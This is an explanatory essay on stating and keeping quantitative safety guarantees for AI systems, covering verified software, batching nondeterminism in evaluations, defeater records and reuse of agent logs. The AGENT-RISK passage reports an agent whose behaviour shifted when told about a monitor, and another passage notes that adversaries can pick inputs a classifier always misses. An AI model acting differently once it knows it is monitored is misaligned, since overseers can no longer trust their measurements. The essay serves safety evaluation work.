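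An AI company could use the same design for some actions. Suppose a learned classifier misses 5 per cent of refunds above the permitted 50 pounds, and there is a 1 per cent chance that a fixed rule against them contains any fault. If nobody is choosing requests to fool the classifier, the chance that an attempted refund above the limit gets through both is at most 0.05 per cent. An adversary can choose requests that the classifier always misses, which raises p_A, the classifier's miss rate, to 1 and the bound to 1 per cent. For improper refunds within the limit, the company still depends on the classifier alone. A second channel also increases false alarms, because either channel can raise one, and their rates add.

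### How verified software fails

The best available evidence for the probability that a channel is imperfect is the record of similar software that people believed they had proved correct. Counting the channel's own failures can't give this probability, because a single failure would prove the channel imperfect.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) looked for bugs in IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi, three verified systems that coordinate several computers over a network. It found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. None were in the verified protocols. The bugs came from false assumptions, mostly where verified code met unverified code, and from mistakes in the specifications and the verification tools. A testing program that focused on these places could detect 13 of the 16 automatically.

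Yang, Chen and colleagues reported a more favourable result in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They found more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs by generating random programs and comparing how different compilers translated them. CompCert has a proof that its main steps preserve a program's meaning, and they found errors only in its unverified parts. After those were fixed, about six years of processor time spent on testing revealed no more wrong translations in CompCert, while every other compiler they tested produced some.

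The researchers in these studies were hunting for faults, so the results don't show how often verified software fails in use, but they do show where to look for faults. All three distributed systems had at least one fault outside the proof, and the faults in Lean's kernel were also in code that no proof covered. A p_B of 1 per cent would have been much too optimistic for any of the three distributed systems as a whole, though perhaps reasonable for the protocols alone. An engineer who wants to claim that a channel is possibly perfect should keep the unverified code around it as small as possible and test that code more thoroughly than the verified part.

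### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that powerful AI systems should come with quantitative safety guarantees. The approach combines a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The same year, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency began Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to develop the idea. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro had made the stronger claim that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence.

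Critics reply that a proof is about symbols, and that nobody can model the relevant parts of the world well enough. For example, a proposed DNA synthesis machine would make a sequence only after a proof that the risk of harm is below a set limit. Predicting whether a new virus would harm people might require simulating the human body, but in 2022 one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered only 20 minutes in the life of an artificially simplified bacterium. Someone would also have to check that the physical machine matched the one in the proof. The critics add that, by one estimate, software accounts for only about a fifth of the failure risk of Mars missions. About half of those missions have failed, so perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

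Supporters answer that engineers can design new systems to be easy to verify, so they don't have to verify arbitrary ones. They also expected AI to become good at writing proofs, and by 2026 it had, as the computer-checked proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis show. But the critics had mostly accepted that AI would help with proofs. They objected mainly to the world model and the specification, and a stronger theorem prover can't detect whether a model has left out a way for a virus to spread.

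In Ord and colleagues' formula, a proof removes the error that occurs while A holds, but the world model is part of A. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the model omits something important, a proof that the risk is below one in a billion doesn't show that the total risk is anywhere near that low. The critics are right about guarantees of this strength for complex physical outcomes. A proof is still useful, because it can rule out many failures and identify the assumptions that people need to test.

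In *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, He, Fan and colleagues (2025) propose that, for robots and self-driving cars, engineers prove that the failure rate is below a threshold, then lower the threshold step by step, instead of proving that the system never fails. They know of no self-driving car that has been shown to be crash-free in real traffic. Their approach lets engineers use statistics, but lower thresholds need more failure-free tests to support them. They cite a threshold of one failure in 10,000 items for robots that handle objects, which 30,000 failure-free trials could support. For their aircraft threshold of one failure in a billion flight hours, testing alone would again take 342,000 years. They also warn that tests in simulation can underestimate the risk if the simulation differs from the real world.

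By 2026 the strongest guarantees for working AI systems covered much narrower claims than the original proposals. Tether's rules about which files an agent may upload are one example, and they still rely on a tested but unproved translation of the computer's records. Engineers could similarly prove that a DNA synthesis machine's software never lets it make a sequence on a fixed list, then estimate the chance that someone had altered the machine or that a part had failed. The proof would not make biologists any more certain that the list contains every dangerous sequence.

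## Writing the guarantee and keeping it valid

A narrow guarantee, such as one about which files an agent may upload, helps other people only if they can see exactly what it covers. Its publisher has to state the target quantity, the bound, the assumptions behind it and the events that end its validity. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends a similar document, a "Validity Case", for regulated AI systems. An assessor would first check that the target is clearly defined and that the measurements fit it, then ask what rules out other interpretations of the result.

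### A form for the claim

Suppose a company wants to know how often its customer-service model reveals private phone numbers. It runs the model on 2,000 fixed prompts. An output breaks the company's written rule if it contains any of 500 listed numbers, with or without spaces between the digits. The testers set the temperature to zero, so the model always picks the highest-scoring token (a word or part of a word) instead of choosing at random. Of the 2,000 outputs, 14 break the rule.

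| Part of the claim | Entry for this evaluation |
|---|---|
| Target quantity, q | How many of the 2,000 prompts make this build of the model break the rule |
| Reading, r | 14 |
| Strict bound, ε | 0 |
| Admissible set, A | Runs of this build on these prompts, at temperature zero and with at most 500 tokens per output, in which the listed assumptions hold |
| Derivation | Each prompt has one possible output, and a program checks all 2,000 |
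| Version covered | Checksums of the model's weights, the serving software, the prompt file and the scoring program |
| Chance that an assumption fails | At most 1.8 per cent |
| End of validity | A changed checksum, a failed check, or an error that the assumptions don't explain |

The bound can be zero because the testers run all 2,000 prompts that the claim covers and the rule requires no judgement. If the rule were "the output is harmful", graders could disagree, and ε would have to allow for their mistakes. The claim doesn't extend to any other prompts.

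Each assumption needs an owner, who is the person or team responsible for checking it.

| Assumption | Owner | Check | Sign of failure | Estimated chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The testers ran the named build | Release team | Compare checksums before and after the run | Checksums differ | 0.1% |
| Each prompt has only one possible output | Serving team | Run all the prompts twice | Outputs differ | 1% |
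| Every output reached the scoring program complete | Testers | Compare the program's input with the server's log | Missing or shortened outputs | 0.1% |
| The program applies the written rule | Its programmer | Score 200 invented outputs with known answers | A wrong verdict | 0.5% |
| Nobody altered the records | Security team | Compare with a checksum held outside the company | Checksums differ | 0.1% |

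The chance that at least one assumption fails is at most the sum of the separate chances, here 1.8 per cent, even if the failures are related. But these percentages are the company's own estimates and may be little better than guesses. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes "very significant difficulties" in getting credible numbers of this kind. Even rough estimates can show which assumption deserves the most work, which in this example is that each prompt has only one possible output.

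### When one prompt has several outputs

That assumption is false on many servers. A server usually processes requests in batches because this is faster. The batch size can change the order in which numbers are added, and so the rounding, which slightly changes the scores of the candidate tokens. If two candidates are nearly tied, the model may choose the other one, and everything it writes afterwards may be different.

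*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such a near-tie. On one run, a model gave the word "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. On another run of the same prompt, "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64 per cent.

In a September 2025 article for *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He concluded that such differences arise mainly because the load on the server varies, which changes the batch size (quoted in Willison, 2025). Users can't see or control this load, because it depends on how many other people are sending requests. The article disputed many engineers' earlier explanation, which blamed processor cores finishing their work in an unpredictable order. Chugh's *Batch-Invariant Kernels* recounts an experiment in which 1,000 outputs for the same prompt agreed for the first 102 tokens,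 after which 992 continued one way and 8 another.

Other measurements from 2025 showed larger effects. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. One model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the combinations. LMSYS tested SGLang, a program for serving language models, and found up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials (*Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025).

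A different output doesn't always change the verdict. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) tested whether batching changes a model's decision to refuse a request. Automatic scoring of three small models suggested that safety verdicts changed in 0.51 per cent of cases. Kadadekar then read 63 of the apparent changes, judged only 17 to be real, and lowered the estimate to about 0.16 per cent. Most of the others were scoring mistakes, often made because the model had refused in different words. Across 15 models, the rate from automatic scoring ranged from 0 to 2.39 per cent.

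This means the second assumption in the company's table fails. The derivation relies on that assumption, so ε = 0 no longer follows. The target quantity is no longer a single number, because the same build could break the rule on 14 prompts in one run and 16 in the next. It is still true that exactly 14 of the *recorded* outputs break the rule, but this may not be what the company's customers want to know.

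The serving team's check could easily have missed the problem. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran the same texts through a model twice, one at a time, and got identical results in every valid test. Differences appeared only when they processed the texts in batches. Even comparing batch sizes can miss the problem by chance. With texts of 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 changed the gap between the two highest scores at about 54 per cent of steps. With texts of 512 tokens, no batch size they tried changed it, because the software added the numbers in the same order each time.

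### Fixing the computation

One way to repair the claim is to make the assumption true by using batch-invariant software, which adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Kadadekar took 55 cases in which a verdict had seemed to change and reran them on vLLM, another widely used serving program. In vLLM's normal mode 22 verdicts changed, while in its batch-invariant mode no verdicts or text changed. This is strong evidence that batching caused those changes, though it covers only three small models on one type of processor. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty report that this approach cuts speed by about half.

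The repair also adds assumptions to the claim. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes the mode as a beta and lists the processors it supports and the models on which developers have validated it. The mode doesn't yet cover some models split across several processors when the size of certain data isn't a multiple of 16 bytes. A second vLLM page with the same title warns that three scheduling features are incompatible with the mode and that vLLM doesn't switch them off automatically. The company would therefore need another row in its table, with an owner who checks the configuration. A new processor, driver or software library can also change the arithmetic, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out, so the claim has to specify which of each is used.

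A simpler fix is to send the prompts one at a time to a server that handles nothing else. This could make the count repeatable on that server without special software. But customers on a busy server would get answers under different conditions, so the count might not apply to them.

Higher numerical precision makes near-ties less likely to flip, but it doesn't rule this out. When Yuan and colleagues used 32 bits per number instead of 16, the standard deviation fell from 9.15 points to zero, but the same model still varied by 0.12 points on a larger set of problems. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw no changed tokens in 32,640 steps at 32 bits. If the steps were independent, this would support an upper limit of about 0.009 per cent on the chance of a changed token per step, or 4.6 per cent for an output of 500 tokens.

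### Widening the bound or accepting a rate

The company could instead keep its ordinary server and allow for a larger error. Suppose batching can change the difference between any two candidate tokens' scores by at most D. If the leading token for a prompt is ahead by more than D at every step, batching can't change any token, so the whole output is fixed. For the other prompts, the company has to assume that either verdict is possible.

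Suppose 1,700 prompts have fixed outputs, 9 of which break the rule, and the other 300 prompts might vary. The true count then lies between 9 and 309, so an estimate at the midpoint, 159, has a maximum error ε of 150. The range could be wider with real models. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's test of a small model on school mathematics problems, 53.8 per cent of outputs differed between batch sizes of 1 and 32. If the same share of the 2,000 outputs could vary, the range would span 1,076 prompts.

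Finding a D that is certain to hold is also hard. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured a largest change of 0.086 on one NVIDIA processor and 0.133 on another, and a third processor might produce a larger change. Murray derived strict limits on rounding errors for small image classifiers, but at 16 bits his test could not certify any images.

The last option is a rate bound, which needs a distribution of serving conditions, such as the server's load over an ordinary month. If batching changes 0.16 per cent of verdicts on average, then an average of 3.2 of the 2,000 verdicts will change per run. The chance that 32 or more change is at most 10 per cent, because otherwise the average would be higher than 3.2. At Kadadekar's highest rate of 2.39 per cent, the average would be about 48.

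Estimating the rate requires running each prompt many times. *The Instability of Safety* (2025), which varied the temperature and the random seed, found that a single run misclassified 7.6 per cent of prompts. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that every model it tested sometimes failed when given the same prompt repeatedly, even under cautious settings.

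Training can lower the rate at which outputs change. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained a model to prefer its first choice by a wider margin, and the share of outputs that differed between batch sizes fell from 53.8 to 38.1 per cent. The model's accuracy also fell, from 35.9 to 33.1 per cent. Tokens still changed at margins as wide as before, so the training improved the bound on the rate but did not improve a strict bound.

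The best repair depends on who relies on the count. A regulator who wants to reproduce it needs the fixed computation. The rate is more informative for a manager who wants to know roughly how often customers will see a private number. But the rate is not enough if someone is trying to extract the numbers, because they can repeat the same prompt until an output reveals one.

### Five kinds of break

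A guarantee can break in five ways, and each calls for a different response.

| What went wrong | Example | How it shows | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stated assumption was false | A prompt listed as having one output has several | A check fails, or repeated readings disagree | Withdraw the bound wherever the assumption may have failed, then repair or narrow the claim |
| An assumption was missing | Engineers left Ariane 5's flight path out of an instrument's specification | An error exceeds ε although every listed check passes | Add the assumption, derive the bound again and review old readings |
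| The derivation had a mistake | Someone combines error limits by the root of the sum of squares and calls the result strict | A second person gets a different bound | Correct the bound for all readings, which may themselves be sound |
| The implementation differed from what was analysed | A program skips a step that the derivation includes | Two programs disagree, or a known answer comes out wrong | Correct the program and discard the readings it affected |
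| The instrument measured the wrong quantity | Testers set a task that an attacker doesn't need to master | The instrument works correctly, but later events contradict the conclusion | Choose a new target quantity, and usually a new instrument |

Batching broke the company's claim by making one of its written assumptions false. If the company hadn't written that assumption down, the cause would have been a missing assumption, which would have been harder to investigate. With the table, staff can see which line failed, which team to ask and which other claims rely on the same line.

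If the error exceeds ε even though all the checks pass, the cause could be a missing assumption, a mistake in the derivation, a faulty program or a check that is too weak. Repeating the derivation is often the easiest first step. Running a second program on the same inputs can then reveal a fault in the first, unless both programs share it.

*Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, by monishver11, describes an implementation fault in vLLM's batch-invariant mode. A test gave the same prompt to two versions of the program. One produced one token at a time, while the other used a small model to guess several tokens ahead and had the main model check them together. The outputs should have been identical, but on L4 GPUs they sometimes diverged after a few dozen tokens.

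The cause was two operations that the batch-invariant mode did not cover. The model's last step, which computes the token scores, never had a batch-invariant version. The other operation had one, but a compiler replaced it with its own code. vLLM's regular tests of the mode missed the compiler problem because they ran without the compiler on the L4. On a different processor, the A100, the two versions agreed in all 20 runs. A company that had read only the documentation would have thought the mode covered its L4 servers.

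Measuring the wrong quantity is the hardest error to notice, because the instrument still seems to work. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) discusses proxy tasks, which testers use when the real task would be too dangerous or expensive to test directly. Failure at a proxy task is reassuring only if doing the dangerous task requires being able to do the proxy. Suppose testers find that a model can't write a new computer attack from scratch. An attacker might only need it to adapt a published one. The testers' score would be accurate, but it wouldn't show whether the model could help that attacker.

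### Looking for new causes of error

Engineers can look for some of these problems before they cause harm by using hazard analysis, in which they ask which events could lead to a bad outcome. For the company's evaluation, they could start with a wrong count and work backwards. The count is wrong if an output differs from the one a customer would get. The output differs if a token score changes, the score changes if the processor adds numbers in a different order, and that order can change with the batch size. The engineers will find this problem only if one of them knows that the order of addition matters.

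Another method is to look for weaknesses in the argument itself. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. A defeater is anything that would weaken or invalidate one of its claims. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the claim that a drone "can safely fly in current wind conditions", where the defeater is unexpected turbulence at higher altitudes.

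Gohar and colleagues found that people often record defeaters (objections) poorly, so later reviewers can't tell why someone raised or dismissed them. They used 46 papers to derive 16 things that a record should include, such as the system version, the reasons for the objection, the conditions in which it applies, the risk remaining after a repair, and the events that should prompt another look. They also recommend keeping rejected objections, because a change to the system can make them valid.

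A card for the company's evaluation might read: "Each prompt has one output, unless the server processes it together with other requests." It would list the build and the serving software, and record batch-invariant mode as the repair. Any change of processor or software would trigger a new review. After the L4 fault, the company could look up which of its claims depended on that repair.

Developers may overlook objections to their own work, or have reasons not to raise them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* therefore recommends that people from outside the company help search for defeaters. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* says independent assessment is warranted when the consequences are severe, people dispute the assumptions, or an institution's incentives make its own review less credible.

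There is little evidence on how many errors these methods find. Gohar and colleagues tried their cards in two case studies, which showed that people can fill them in, but left user studies for later. The evidence for comparing independent instruments is better because it includes actual faults. Comparing two ways of generating text exposed the L4 problem, and a second proof checker caught several of the attacks on Lean's kernel in 2026. But both comparisons also missed faults. The two versions of vLLM agreed on the A100, and Lean's official kernel and nanoda once accepted the same false proof.

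### Reusing evidence after a change

The company can run its 2,000 prompts again whenever it changes the model. Repeating a long test of an AI agent costs much more, so developers may want to reuse old results. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) work out in *AGENT-RISK* when an existing agent's logs are enough to tell what a changed version would do. They assume that the developer has declared every change, and that the agent doesn't behave differently because it knows about the change. An unannounced update to a tool, the serving software or a model that keeps its old name would break the first assumption.

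One experiment used logs of 7,200 runs in which an agent could execute any command it proposed. The aim was to find out how often harm would occur if a program refused risky commands and let the agent try something else. The logs couldn't determine the exact rate because they didn't show what the agent would do after a refusal. They were consistent with a harm rate of 24.4 to 34.5 per cent for one version of the program, and 10.0 to 45.1 per cent for a stricter version.

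Zhao and colleagues then restored the computer to its saved state just before each refusal and ran only the rest of the task. This gave harm rates of 27.9 and 15.8 per cent for the two versions, close to the 28.8 and 16.5 per cent in full live tests. A company with a 25 per cent limit would have rejected the first version and approved the second on either set of results.

The guarantee also depends on whether the old logs show when each harmful action took place. For a program that stops the agent instead of letting it retry, Zhao and colleagues could certify a harm rate of at most 6.4 per cent with those times. Without them, the lowest limit they could certify was 15.9 per cent, because the harm might have come before the stop.

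Zhao and colleagues found that an old model's logs were of no use for a new model. Given the same inputs and random seeds, the old model reproduced every logged run they checked, but the new one reproduced none of 99. In another experiment, telling the agent about the new program made it give up more often than expected from the logs. A claim about an agent should therefore expire when the developer replaces the model or someone adds information about the monitor to the agent's instructions.

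### What safety reports claim

AI developers publish test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models, and may also write safety cases. The claims in these documents can be counts, rates or judgements. "The model broke the rule on 14 of these 2,000 prompts" is a count, and can be strictly true of the recorded outputs. "The model breaks the rule in 0.7 per cent of conversations" is a rate, so it needs a distribution of conversations and a confidence level. "The model is unlikely to help someone carry out a serious attack" is a judgement that may draw on many counts and rates, but also depends on assumptions about attackers and the quality of the testing.

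The conclusions that matter most for safety tend to be judgements. Barnett and Thiergart examined the safety plans of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2024. The plans relied on testing whether a model could do proxy tasks, and on the implicit assumption that a model that fails them probably lacks dangerous abilities. This doesn't strictly bound a model's ability, and it gives no rate bound either, since nobody has a random sample of possible attacks. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* reported no known standard guidelines in 2025 for how developers should assess their confidence in such judgements, so two companies could call a risk "low" and mean quite different things.

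### Declaring and justifying assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators make developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. They list three assumptions for tests of existing models: the testers have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm, the proxy tasks are valid, and the testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. Seven more apply when developers use today's tests to predict what future models will be able to do. One is that warning signs appear early enough for someone to notice them before a dangerous ability develops.

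They think developers might be able to justify the assumptions about existing models when the risk is misuse by human attackers, but they see no clear way to do so when the risk is an AI system causing harm on its own. They want the regulator to halt development, and possibly some uses of existing models, if a developer can't justify an assumption.

This would be a demanding rule, since Barnett and Thiergart say that many of the assumptions can't currently be justified well. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* is more flexible. It would let the amount of evidence required depend on how severe and reversible the possible errors are and on what alternatives exist, and it accepts that people can sometimes act reasonably before ruling out every other explanation. The two proposals differ mostly on what to do when an assumption lacks support. Both would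 have developers defend their assumptions to someone else, which is useful even if a regulator never halts anything.

Reviewers can use a published list to find weak checks as well as missing assumptions. If the company had published its table, a reviewer who knew about batching could have seen that running the prompts twice on an idle server proves very little, and asked for a test on a busy one.
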